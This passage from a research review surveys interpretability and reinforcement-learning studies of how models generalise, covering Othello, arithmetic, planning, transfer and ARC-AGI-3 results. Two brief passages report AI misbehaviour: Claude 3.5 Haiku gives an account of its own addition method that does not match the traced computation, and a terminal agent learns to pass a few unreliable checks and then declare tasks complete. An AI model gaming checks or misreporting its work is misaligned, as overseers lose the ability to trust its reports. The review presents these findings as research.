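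The successful probe was a small neural network. A linear probe, which only takes weighted sums of the activations, was wrong on more than 20% of squares. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, traced this failure to the choice of categories. The network represents whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, not whether it is black or white. A linear probe for "mine", "yours" and "empty" was right on up to 99.6% of squares. A probe can therefore fail because researchers chose the wrong variable, even when the network represents the information they are looking for in another form.

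Nanda and colleagues also found that in the second half of a game, the network often computed the correct set of legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board. They suggest that simpler rules may be enough late in the game, when there are few empty squares and most of them are legal moves.

### How local rules produce the board

A person would keep track of the board by updating it after every move. The network can't do this because a game can last 60 moves and the network has only eight layers in which to make successive updates. A 2024 post, *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, proposed that the network instead combines many independent rules of thumb, each for a small part of the board. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from that work. If a player has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, one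 neuron marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. The rule doesn't apply to the same pattern elsewhere on the board, and when it is wrong, other rules correct it. A commenter on the post argued that combining rules this way may be close to the best method available to a network of this design.

Singh and colleagues automated the search for such rules. For each neuron, they tried to predict its activation from a chain of at most four yes-or-no questions about the board. In one of the later layers, this explained over 70% of the variation in activation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. They then ablated the neurons associated with one line of discs that makes a move legal. For moves away from the centre of the board, the move's probability fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of positions where that line made the move legal, compared with 0.8% where a different line did. The effect was therefore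 specific to that line, but in most positions something else in the network still supported the move.

Rules for finding legal moves would also explain why, in the inductive bias probe, networks trained on Othello tended to confuse boards that allow the same moves. The networks have a world model, but one adapted to the task they were trained on.

### How language models add

The same question arises for addition in language models, and addition does have a short general procedure. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) searched four models, the largest with 70 billion parameters, for the neurons that mattered most when adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing numbers up to about 1,000. In the eight-billion-parameter model they studied most closely, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough for most of the performance. They could match 91%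 of these neurons to a simple rule. On the prompt "226 − 68 =", for example, one neuron responds because the answer lies between 150 and 180, and others respond to whether a number is even. Each slightly raises the score of 158, and together they give it the highest score.

Ablating all the neurons for one type of rule lowered accuracy from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on problems the rule applied to, and by less on other problems. Nikankin and colleagues concluded that the models used a "bag of heuristics" rather than a single algorithm or a table of memorized answers. In a model with published training checkpoints, the heuristics developed gradually, with no sign that they had replaced an earlier method. However, the rule categories came from patterns that people could recognize, and a neuron counted as a match if it overlapped with a rule by more than 60%. This classification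 could miss an organized computation that uses these neurons as parts.

Lindsey and colleagues found some of that organization when they traced 36 + 59 through Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model works on the size of the answer and on its last digit in parallel:

| Pathway | What it takes from the numbers | What it looks up | What it gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rough size | One is near 36, the other near 57 | A number near 36 plus one near 60 | The sum is near 92 |
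| Last digit | One ends in 6, the other in 9 | 6 + 9 | The sum ends in 5 |

Of the numbers ending in 5, 95 is the closest to 92, so the two pathways together select it. The rough pathway can be off by several units without changing the answer, but an estimate below 90 would be closer to 85, which would make the tens digit wrong by one. *Close enough?* (2026) gives a similar account of errors in much longer sums, in which noise pushes a carry over a digit boundary and changes a digit by one.

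When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it had got 95, its answer described the schoolbook method of adding the ones and carrying the 1. The traced computation was the same as before, so the model's explanation did not match the method it had used.

The feature for 6 + 9 was also active in many texts that aren't written as sums. In one, a table of astronomical measurements, the model had to predict the end of an interval of about 39 minutes that began at minute 6. In another, it had to predict the publication year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The first volume appeared in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature for 6 + 9 with the one for 9 + 9, the prediction changed to 1998. The model therefore uses the same addition feature in very different settings, which is part of what a general capability requires.

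### Whether larger models add more uniformly

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three mid-sized models represent numbers as points on a helix. They propose that the models add by rotating these points, much as the small networks did for modular addition. This would be a single algorithm rather than the many heuristics Nikankin and colleagues describe, but the two accounts may partly describe the same mechanism. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) summarizes evidence that language models represent numbers with slow waves, which track size, and fast waves, which track properties such as whether a number is even. A neuron that responds to sums near 92 could be reading a slow wave, and one that responds to sums ending in 5 could be reading a wave that repeats every ten.

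The method also depends on how the model receives numbers. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports on models trained from scratch on addition. When numbers were split into several tokens, the models had to compute each part of the answer modulo 1,000, and they developed wave-like representations. When each number was a single token, several strategies worked, and the optimizer influenced which one a model learned.

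There is good evidence that models use the same components when a sum is written in different ways. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) compared arithmetic written as symbols, computer code and word problems in models with one to eight billion parameters. The neurons mostly followed the same heuristics in all three, with less agreement for division. In *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), an eight-billion-parameter model used its ordinary base-10 addition for cyclic concepts, where clock arithmetic applies. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) links shared components to performance, according to its title.

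There is weaker evidence that models use one method for every digit position and for numbers of every length. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) found separate circuits for units, tens and hundreds in addition and subtraction. It describes this structure as far more organized than earlier work had suggested, but a model with a separate circuit for each position has no obvious way to handle a position absent from its training data.

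*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tested commercial models without examining their internals. It derived a formula for how accuracy should fall as numbers get longer if a model uses the same method at every length. Gemini Flash and DeepSeek fitted the formula, but the more powerful Gemini Pro did so only when the prompt made it work through a specified procedure digit by digit. The paper suggests that Gemini Pro may otherwise use different algorithms for different lengths. This evidence is indirect, but it does not support the idea that stronger models settle on one method. The 70-billion-parameter model that Nikankin and colleagues studied gave results similar to those of the smaller ones.

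Gradient descent can find an exact procedure for addition when a network is trained only to add. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, trained a small transformer to add six-digit numbers accurately and worked out its algorithm. They then copied its weights into a larger network and trained the larger network on 80% subtraction and 20% addition. It used the copied circuits for both operations.

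### Plans in Sokoban, chess and verse

Planning is a stronger candidate for a general mechanism, because the same search can serve many goals. In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. Boxes can't be pulled, so a single push into a corner can make a level impossible to finish. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examined an agent that learned this game by model-free reinforcement learning, with no built-in planner.

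Bush and colleagues used probes to find plans in the agent's activations and followed how the plans formed. When they changed the plans, the agent's behaviour changed accordingly. The plans appeared during training at the same time as the agent's ability to benefit from extra computation, which suggests that the agent keeps revising a plan when it has more time.

The agent's method resembled a search that works forwards from the start and backwards from the goal in parallel. Such a search can have far fewer routes to check. With three options per step, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 routes of ten steps, but only 2 × 3⁵ = 486 routes of five steps from the two ends combined.

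The result goes further than the theorems on world models, which don't establish whether an agent plans with what it knows. It also supports Wentworth's position over Vendrov's on whether training produces search, although Sokoban may be close to the random mazes that Vendrov treated as an exception.

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues found in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) that the chess program Leela represents good future moves, and that its choice of move depends on these representations in certain positions.

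Lindsey and colleagues found a simpler kind of planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model had to write a second line that rhymed with one ending in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before it wrote that line's first word, and they influenced the words leading up to the rhyme. In 25 other poems, the researchers inserted "rabbit" or "green" as the planned word, and the line ended with it 70% of the time. They found planned words in only about half the poems they examined, so the model may not always plan, or their method may miss some plans.

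### A shared workspace

A network could handle more unseen tasks if its parts could use one another's results. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They traced one path through the network from "Dallas" to "Texas" to "Austin", and another directly from "Dallas" to "Austin". When they replaced the features for Texas with those for California, the answer became "Sacramento". The part of the network that finds capitals could therefore use a state that another part had supplied.

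Similar sharing occurs between languages. The researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and 20 of the 27 features they had labelled as multilingual were active in all three. When they replaced the features for "opposite" with English-derived features for "synonym", the model produced a suitable synonym in each language, but only when the new features were set to several times their normal strength. Claude 3.5 Haiku also shared more features between translations of the same text than a smaller model did. This suggests that scale can make some mechanisms more general, even if the arithmetic studies don't show it.

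Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, make the broader claim that the representations a model can put into words work like a global workspace. In neuroscience, the global workspace is a proposed system that makes a small part of the brain's activity available for speech, reasoning and other uses, while most processing remains automatic. They looked for something similar in language models with a tool called the Jacobian lens. The lens finds concepts that the model is ready to put into words by measuring how activations affect later outputs, averaged over many contexts (*Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?*, 2026). Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, place these representations in a band of intermediate layers.

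If the claim is right, a concept in the workspace is available to many processes, possibly in combinations that training never included. That would help explain success on unseen tasks, but it wouldn't guarantee that the model combines the concepts correctly. The lens also selects representations by their effect on words, so it may miss shared mechanisms that the model can't put into words. Anthropic's researchers did the work, and the company invited outside commentary. Dehaene and Naccache, two of the neuroscientists who developed the workspace theory, write that the report changed partly in response to their questions.

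### Fractured representations

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) doubt that good outputs imply good internal organization. They hypothesize that gradient descent tends to produce "fractured entangled representations", in which the network stores the same information several times in separate pieces (fractured) and functions that should be independent interfere with each other (entangled).

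Kumar and colleagues' main examples are small networks that each draw one picture. The network receives the coordinates of a point and outputs its colour, so running it on every point produces the whole image. Some of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures over many generations by choosing the ones they liked. The researchers trained other networks by gradient descent to draw the same pictures, and the outputs were almost identical. They then varied one weight at a time. In a Picbreeder network that draws a skull, single weights controlled meaningful changes, such as opening the mouth. In the network trained by gradient descent to draw the same skull, changing a weight usually distorted the picture in ways that didn't correspond to its parts.

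This shows that a network can produce a perfect output without useful internal parts. It is weaker evidence about large models, because each trained network had only one picture to learn. One skull gives no information about how mouths or eyes vary, so a reusable "mouth" component would not have lowered the loss. Picbreeder's networks, by contrast, had produced many different pictures before their final ones. Language models train on extremely varied text, and the shared features for addition and for translated words suggest that variety produces some reusable parts.

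*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) discusses the hypothesis and stresses that two networks can agree on all ordinary data but respond differently to interventions, so ordinary test scores would not reveal the fracture. In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, Freeborn (2026) argues that networks often understand a subject, in the sense that they contain a model of real regularities that supports reliable predictions. But he thinks this understanding usually consists of fragments that are reliable locally, with few principles that apply everywhere.

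The Othello network fits both descriptions. It stores separate versions of the rule for capturing discs for different squares, where a person would use a single rule, but it still makes legal moves from positions that could never occur in a game.

### When many heuristics make a general capability

A collection of heuristics can count as a general capability if they combine to give right answers in cases that training never covered. For example, a network could add any two numbers below 100 by combining the last digit of the sum, which depends on only 100 possible pairs of final digits, with a good enough estimate of the sum's size. It could learn both heuristics from a fraction of the 10,000 possible sums and then answer the rest.

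Whether such a collection of rules is sufficient depends on the task. A move in Othello is legal if a line from the chosen square, in one of eight directions, encloses between one and six discs. There are only 960 such lines from the 60 playable squares, so a finite set of local rules can cover them all. Numbers can be any length, so a finite set of rules tied to particular digit positions will fail once the numbers are long enough. Nikankin and colleagues make a similar contrast between board games and arithmetic.

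A test to distinguish a general procedure from a set of separate rules should use problems that the procedure handles as usual but the rules don't cover. For example, a developer could train a network on sums that include 6 + 9 in the ones column but never in the tens column, then test it on the missing sums. A network that uses one digit-adding mechanism for every column should get them right. A network with separate rules for each column might estimate the size of the answers, but it would not have been trained on the exact tens digit.

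Researchers could look for the components of a trained model that compute 6 + 9 in the ones column and ablate them. If the model then also fails at 6 + 9 in the tens column, the two columns share a mechanism. If the tens column is unaffected, the model probably learned it separately, and a forecaster should not expect the skill to extend to longer numbers. The equivalent test for the Sokoban agent would keep the same rules but use larger levels that require longer plans than any in training.

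## Whether reinforcement learning transfers beyond the practised tasks

When developers train a language model further with reinforcement learning, they choose every problem it practises at that stage. If the model then improves on other kinds of problem, the improvement must have come from practising the chosen ones, so developers can measure transfer directly.

### Rewarding only the final answer

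In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), each training problem has an answer that a program can check, such as a number. The model writes out a solution, and the program gives a reward of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, regardless of the reasoning that led to it.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common version of reinforcement learning, has the model attempt each problem several times and gives each attempt an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success has an advantage of about 1.73 and each failure about −0.58. The update makes the tokens of successful attempts more likely and those of failed attempts less likely. If all eight attempts succeed, or all eight fail, every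 advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) has nothing to reinforce on a problem that the model never solves. This raises the question of whether RLVR can add abilities or only make a model more reliable at what it could already do occasionally.

### The dispute over base models

Researchers study this question with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

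Suppose a base model has a 5% chance of solving each of 100 problems on any one attempt. After RLVR, the model solves 60 of them 90% of the time and never solves the other 40. With one attempt per problem, the trained model solves 54% of the problems on average, compared with 5% for the base model. With 64 attempts per problem, the trained model solves 60%, while the base model solves 96%.

*When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (Barzilai, Wolf and Basri, 2026) summarizes 2025 results from Yang Yue and colleagues on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In many cases, RLVR raised pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct, only when k was small. With large k, the trained models often did worse than their base models. One interpretation is that RLVR concentrates the base model's probability on solutions it could already produce.

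*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) traces the losses mainly to problems that the base model solves very rarely. If a single attempt succeeds 1% of the time, 256 attempts will include a success 92% of the time, but a training group of eight attempts will include one only 8% of the time. Training therefore seldom reinforces the rare solution, and updates from other problems can erase it. In a study of 3,000 problems, ordinary GRPO lost some of these rare solutions. A modified version that kept the model close to its original behaviour on risky problems preserved them, which suggests that the losses come at least partly from the training method.

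Other researchers have found gains that sharpening does not obviously explain. Lifan Yuan and colleagues trained models on invented functions that transform strings, and found that reinforcement learning could teach a model to apply one function to the output of another. In *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), Yin, Fu and colleagues tested a four-billion-parameter model on 90 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. RLVR raised pass@k for every k up to 32, although the base model might overtake the trained one with more attempts.

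A high pass@k does not always reflect ability, because the checker tests only the final answer. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,000 random guesses would include the right one 63% of the time. Language models give almost every text some tiny probability, so with enough attempts a base model could "solve" nearly anything. The comparison is informative only when k is small enough that lucky guesses are rare.

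### Practice on joined problems

*Composition-RL* (Xu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) made new training problems by joining old ones. In one example, the first problem asks for the sum of the values of n for which |2n − 7| = 3, and the answer is 7. The second is an algebra exercise that contains the number 1. The joined problem calls the first answer X, defines Y as 6 less than X, and replaces the 1 in the exercise with Y. The model has to find X before it can finish the exercise, and a program checks only the final answer.

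As a 4B model trained on 12,000 competition problems, the share that it solved on every attempt rose from near zero to over 50% within 50 training steps and settled at about 75%. Only about 3,000 problems were still useful for training, so the researchers made the problems harder again by joining them together.

Xu and colleagues then tested two groups of their models on triples, chains of three joined problems. One group had trained on the original single problems and the other on pairs.

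| Model size | Accuracy on triples after training on single problems | After training on pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 4B | 40.3% | 69.4% |
| 8B | 46.4% | 73.7% |
| 14B | 70.1% | 80.4% |
| 30B | 58.5% | 78.4% |

The comparison used the same base model, pool of source problems, optimizer and number of updates. The number of different training problems may have differed, because the full set of pairs contains about 199,000. That number made only a modest difference on ordinary benchmarks, though. The 4B model averaged 28.1% after training on 12,000 single problems, 30.3% after 12,000 pairs and 31.4% after the full set.

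Two further controls suggest that the link between the problems matters. When Xu and colleagues put the same two problems side by side without linking them, the average fell to 24.8%. When they supplied the intermediate value, so that the model did not have to work it out, the average was 28.0%, no better than with single problems.

The gain on triples looks larger than the change in the underlying skill, because a model has to get all three parts right. If the parts fail independently, 40.3% on triples corresponds to about 74% on each part, and 69.4% to about 89%. The models trained on pairs had also practised the unusual wording that links the parts. The models trained on single problems could already solve many triples, so pair training improved an existing ability to chain problems. The result is still good evidence of transfer to longer chains than any in training.

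In *Verifiable Environments Are LEGO Bricks*, Xiang, Tang and colleagues (2026) automated the joining of environments with a system called RACES. It uses 300 environments, which are small programs that each generate an input, describe a task and compute the right output. If one environment produces a list and another takes a list as input, RACES can chain them. The model may have to carry out the chain, work out the order of shuffled steps, or pick the right steps from a set that includes decoys.

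Xiang and colleagues tested the trained models on six benchmarks of mathematics, code, puzzles, instruction following and long documents, none of which they had used to build the environments. A 4B model averaged 49.2 before this training, 50.4 after training on all 300 environments separately, and 50.8 after training on combinations of only 50. A 14B model averaged 48.2, 48.8 and 50.2. For the 4B model, combining 50 environments beat training on all 300 separately by a slight 0.4 points, and they call the performance "comparable" in their summary. Training on combinations of all 300 raised the averages to 51.9 for the 4B model and 51.3 for the 14B model.

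Reward during training predicted transfer poorly. The 4B model that practised the environments separately earned more reward throughout training than the one that practised combinations, but its benchmark average soon levelled off near 50.5 while the other model's kept improving. Longer chains helped up to five steps, but the average fell slightly with six, where the model succeeded too rarely to learn much.

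### Practising the parts and practising the whole

If models can recombine skills freely, practice on single steps alone should prepare them for long tasks. He, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, using simple operations on data structures. In a single-step task, the model might have to insert 4 at position 2 of the list [1, 2, 3], counting from zero, which gives [1, 2, 4, 3]. In a composed task, it might then have to delete the item at position 0 and insert 5 at position 1, which gives [2, 5, 4, 3].

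In one experiment, some copies of a 4B model were trained only on single steps and others only on composed tasks, for the same number of training steps. Single-step training often improved single-step accuracy but did not reliably help on composed tasks. Composed training greatly improved accuracy on composed tasks and did about as well as single-step training on single steps. The contrast was sharpest on a task that splits into branches and later merges their results. All the models were nearly perfect on its individual steps, but on longer versions of the whole task, the model trained on single steps fell to almost zero accuracy. The model trained on whole tasks did much better, though its accuracy also fell sharply as the problems grew.

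Small errors partly explain why practice on single steps transfers less easily to long tasks. A model that gets 98% of single steps right will complete 30 dependent steps without a mistake only 55% of the time. The error rate may also be higher in the middle of a long task, where situations arise that are rare in single-step practice. Transfer from long tasks to single steps is easier. If a wrong first step ruins the whole task, a model that usually completes the task must usually get the first step right.

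Practice on single problems can help with longer tasks. Xu and colleagues found that further reinforcement learning on ordinary problems raised a 1.5B mathematics model's accuracy by 2.3 points on single problems and 6.6 points on pairs. Accuracy on pairs should rise when the model solves each problem more reliably, even if it has learned nothing about combining them.

The composed training of He and colleagues improved performance only modestly on tasks that needed an additional skill, such as calculating in several dimensions or turning a story about clinic appointments into a formal data structure. Practice at combining skills did not make up for a skill that the model had not practised.

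Reinforcement learning extended to larger problems better than supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate written solutions. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (Fu and Liu, 2026) found a similar advantage on four benchmarks that test new combinations of familiar parts. In one benchmark, the model translates commands such as "jump twice and turn left" into a sequence of actions. When the test sequences were longer than those in training, an 8B model scored 11.9% after supervised training and 18.5% after reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward. The supervised models often defaulted to combinations that were frequent in training. With several attempts per problem, however, the two methods had comparable results, so reinforcement learning had mostly made the model more likely to give a correct answer on the first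 attempt.

### When a final answer can teach the steps

RLVR never says which step of a solution was right. Barzilai and colleagues analyse when it can nevertheless teach the right sequence of steps. Their simplified model already has a fixed set of skills and picks one at each step. For each skill at each step, they define a task-advantage ratio:

ρ = P(success if the model picks the skill) / P(success if it picks something else).

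They prove that an update changes the model's preference for the skill, on average, in proportion to

P(picked, given success) × (1 − P(picked)) × (1 − 1/ρ).

The last factor determines the direction. Training reinforces the skill when picking it makes success more likely (ρ > 1) and suppresses it when picking it makes success less likely (ρ < 1), even if the skill is part of the correct solution. If the model never picks the skill, the first factor is zero, so training can't reinforce it.

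If the correct skill at every step has a ratio of at least 1 + α throughout training, for some fixed α above zero, and every wrong skill has a ratio below 1, RLVR learns the whole sequence in a number of updates that grows with the square of its length. A sequence ten times as long therefore takes roughly a hundred times as many updates. The ratio depends on how well a solution can recover from a mistake. If each wrong step leaves an 80% chance of still passing the check, α is at least 0.25, however long the sequence is. The joined mathematics problems should give an even clearer signal, because only 0.43% of the attempts that Xu and colleagues analysed had both a wrong intermediate value and a right final answer.

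Parity problems are the opposite extreme. A secret subset of the input bits determines the answer, and the model must decide whether to count each bit. If it makes one wrong decision, its final answer is right half the time, the same as a guess. A correct decision about one bit therefore helps only when all the others are correct too. With 30 bits and a model that starts by choosing at random, α is about one in 500 million, so learning would take impossibly long.

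Training can also settle on a worse solution than one the model already produces. In an example from Barzilai and colleagues, the model receives a 1 or a 2, with equal probability, and writes two digits. Writing "1, 1" always earns the reward, writing "2, 2" earns it only if the input was 1, and writing a mixed pair never earns it. For each digit, the model writes 1 with probability p, regardless of the input.

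The model succeeds with probability p if the first digit is 1 and (1 − p)/2 if it is 2. The ratio of these probabilities is 2p/(1 − p), so the correct first digit, 1, has the higher chance of success only when p is above one third. Training that starts at p = 0.4 reaches the perfect solution, while training that starts at p = 0.3 makes "2, 2" increasingly likely and ends with a success rate of 50%.

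This small example reproduces the pattern that Yue and colleagues reported. At p = 0.3, the untrained model earns the reward on 33.5% of its attempts, and with 50 attempts it succeeds at least 99% of the time whichever digit it sees. Training raises the single-attempt success rate to 50%, but the trained model never succeeds after seeing a 2, however many attempts it gets.

A real language model could learn to respond differently to a 1 and a 2, so it might not get stuck here. The analysis also assumes that training changes only how often the model picks each skill, not the skills themselves. The analysis can explain how recombination succeeds or fails, but it is not evidence that RLVR only recombines skills.

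### Agents whose skills hardly changed

A terminal agent is a language model that completes tasks on a computer by typing commands and reading the results. In *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents*, Yao, Pang and colleagues (2026) examined whether reinforcement learning changed the skills of an agent with 8 billion parameters. They listed 60 skills, such as running a test program or installing a package, and had another language model record which ones the agent used on each of 589 tasks before and after training.

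Skills that were rare before training mostly stayed rare, and skills that had tended to occur together still did, with a correlation of 0.83 between the records from before and after. Training did change which skills the agent used for which task. Yao and colleagues measured how similar each pair of tasks was in the skills the agent used, and the similarities before training had a correlation of only 0.27 with those after. They conclude that reinforcement learning mainly shapes higher-level behaviour, such as checking a result before finishing, which determines when the agent uses each skill.

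These records would miss skills that aren't on the fixed list, as well as improvements in how well an agent uses the skills that are. The correlation of 0.27 may also make the change look larger than it is, because an agent can solve the same task in different ways on different runs even without further training.

Yao and colleagues found stronger evidence by varying what the agent knew before reinforcement learning. They fine-tuned two copies of the model on the same number of example solutions, about 13,600, but one set covered a narrow range of skills and the other a wide range. The two copies then scored about the same. After identical reinforcement learning, the copy with the wider range of skills was substantially better. This would be expected if reinforcement learning uses skills the model already has.

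Yao and colleagues found that what their agent learned carried over to other kinds of task. They divided the training tasks into eight domains, and training on only four of them did not give a lower overall score than training on all eight. Training on only debugging and system administration gave a lower score, but it was still well above the score before reinforcement learning. Scores rose even in untrained domains such as data processing and numerical work.

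In one setting, training also taught a shortcut. The agent received partial reward for passing some of a task's checks, many of which were unreliable. An agent that started with a narrow range of skills improved on the training tasks but got worse on other benchmarks, mainly because it learned to satisfy a few checks and then declare the task complete. With the same rewards but a wider range of initial skills, the agent improved on the other benchmarks too. Yao and colleagues suggest that an agent able to do the tasks properly has less need for the shortcut.

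### From mathematics to conversation and back

Many useful tasks have no answer that a program can check. For open-ended conversation, developers usually train a reward model, a separate network that predicts which responses people would prefer, and use its scores as the reward. Yin and colleagues compared this method with training on program-checked answers, using the same 4B base model, the same optimizer and 5,000 prompts for each.

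| Test | Base model | RLVR on mathematics | Reward model on chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 71.6 | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| AIME (harder mathematics) | 7.7 | 14.3 | 11.7 |
| HumanEval (code) | 58.5 | 82.9 | 82.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (conversation) | 4.3 | 29.9 | 61.2 |
| Arena-Hard (conversation) | 26.5 | 64.2 | 79.4 |

Training on mathematics improved coding about as much as training on chat did, even though the mathematics problems contained almost no programming. It also improved conversation, but much less than chat training did. Chat training nearly matched mathematics training on mathematics and coding, except on the hardest competition problems, although none of its rewards were based on a reference answer.

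Both the prompts and the reward contribute to the gap in conversation. When Yin and colleagues kept the mathematics prompts and replaced the checking program with the reward model, the AlpacaEval score rose by only 4.4 points. With prompts from a wide range of subjects, the same replacement added 12.7 points. The reward model helps most when the prompts allow responses to differ in more than the final answer.

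Both kinds of training probably made the model better at using what it had learned in pretraining. Conversation practice is unlikely to have taught it much new mathematics, and most of the mathematical gain was in place after only 1,000 prompts. Better formatting can explain only a small part of the gain, because just 1.8% of the model's MATH500 answers before training were correct but in the wrong format. The share of answers with reasoning errors fell from 26.6% to about 20% with either kind of training.

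### New combinations and new skills

Most of these results fit the view that reinforcement learning recombines skills the base model already has. The best evidence is that agents with wider initial skills gained more from the same training, and that chat practice improved mathematics almost as much as mathematics practice did. The modest gains on tasks that needed an unpractised skill also support this view. The composition experiments are consistent with it but can't establish it, because neither Xu and colleagues nor Xiang and colleagues tested whether the models lacked any of the component skills beforehand.

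Recombining existing skills can still produce abilities that are new for practical purposes. Suppose a task takes 30 steps and the base model picks the right skill half the time at each step. It would complete the task about once in a billion attempts, so no realistic test would detect the ability. If training on shorter chains makes each choice reliable, the model can start to complete the task regularly. Testing the base model on the individual skills and shorter chains would give forecasters some warning of this, which its scores on long tasks would not.

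Reinforcement learning is not inherently limited to recombining existing skills. The Sokoban agent learned to plan with no pretraining on text. Language models may differ because they rarely produce correct attempts at hard problems, and pretraining has already given them so many skills that the easiest way to increase reward is to use those skills better. The training runs were also short. Yin and colleagues used 60 rounds of updates and Xiang and colleagues used up to 300 steps, so much longer runs might build skills that these did not.

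Reinforcement learning may have given a model a new skill if the trained model can solve a problem that the base model cannot solve in the same large number of attempts. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) uses this criterion and argues that training in a suitable order can meet it, because a model cannot learn from rewards on problems it never solves without some outside structure. But a newly solved problem might still require only a new combination of old skills. A stricter test would use an invented operation that is absent from the pretraining text and that the base model cannot perform or assemble from operations it knows. The developer would reward the model on simple problems that use the operation, then test it on a different kind of task that also needs it. Success on that task would be hard to explain as a recombination of old skills.

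## How deployed models do on new tasks

People who test a commercial language model from outside the company rarely know what it was trained on, unlike the researchers in the reinforcement learning experiments. In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Epoch AI, a research organization that measures AI progress, says it would like to see how models do on unusual tasks, but that outsiders can't tell which tasks are unusual for a model without knowing its training data. Anyone who claims that a deployed model can do unseen tasks therefore has to argue that the tasks were unseen.

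### Leaked and altered questions

Most scores for deployed models come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. Most benchmarks are public, so their questions can end up in the training text. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) explains that a model can then score well by memorizing the answers, which researchers call contamination. Suppose a model can solve 60% of a benchmark's questions by itself and has also memorized the answers to a random quarter of them. It will score 25% + 0.6 × 75% = 70%, and someone who sees only the score can't tell that the extra ten points came from memorization.

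Researchers can test for memorized answers by changing details that shouldn't affect a question's difficulty. In this example, new names and numbers would bring the score back down to 60%. Kearns cites several studies from 2024 and 2025 in which paraphrasing the questions, or changing the names in arithmetic problems, greatly changed models' scores. Newer models have since replaced the ones in those studies, so the size of the effect may be quite different today.

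The results of such a test can be hard to interpret. A lower score may mean that the new wording is harder, or that the model relied on a shortcut in the old wording. A stable score makes memorized answers unlikely, but the model may still have been trained on thousands of problems built on the same template, in which case the altered questions would be new examples of a task it was trained on.

A model can't have memorized an answer that nobody had when its developer trained it. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) mentions that OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol has solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing open problem about networks of points and lines. This is better evidence of novelty than any score on old questions. But one success on a famous problem doesn't show how often the model fails on others, and the proof may combine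 techniques that are common in the mathematical literature, just as RLVR can produce new results by combining old skills in new ways.

OpenAI also points to a demonstration by the academic Ethan Mollick, in which the same model beat a randomized challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*. The game came out after the model's training data ended, but it is a sequel, and the training text may well have included guides to the first game.

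### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that designs tests for AI systems, tried to build tasks on which earlier knowledge would be of little use. *ARC-AGI-3* (Henry, Wexler and colleagues, 2026) introduced these tasks, which are abstract, turn-based games without instructions. After each action, a model receives only a text version of the new screen and the current level number. It has to discover what its actions do, infer the rules, guess the goal and plan how to reach it. In one game, the player has to get through a maze with guards and moving patrols.

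The score measures how efficiently a model learns as well as whether it finishes. ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play the games, and for each level it took the median number of actions among the people who completed it. A model loses marks if it needs more actions than that, so a score of 60% doesn't mean it solved 60% of the games. ARC Prize says people can solve all of the games, but OpenAI estimates from ARC Prize's records that the average tester would have scored only 48% on the public ones.

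When ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, the best commercial model scored 0.50%, by the scoring in the April revision of the benchmark's paper. GPT-5.6 Sol later reached 7.8%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's next flagship model, scored 62.7% on ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9% on one that uses OpenAI's own memory features. A harness is the program that passes a model's actions to the test, returns the results and controls how much of the earlier conversation the model can still see.

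ARC Prize ran Astra at several levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness with OpenAI's memory features |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

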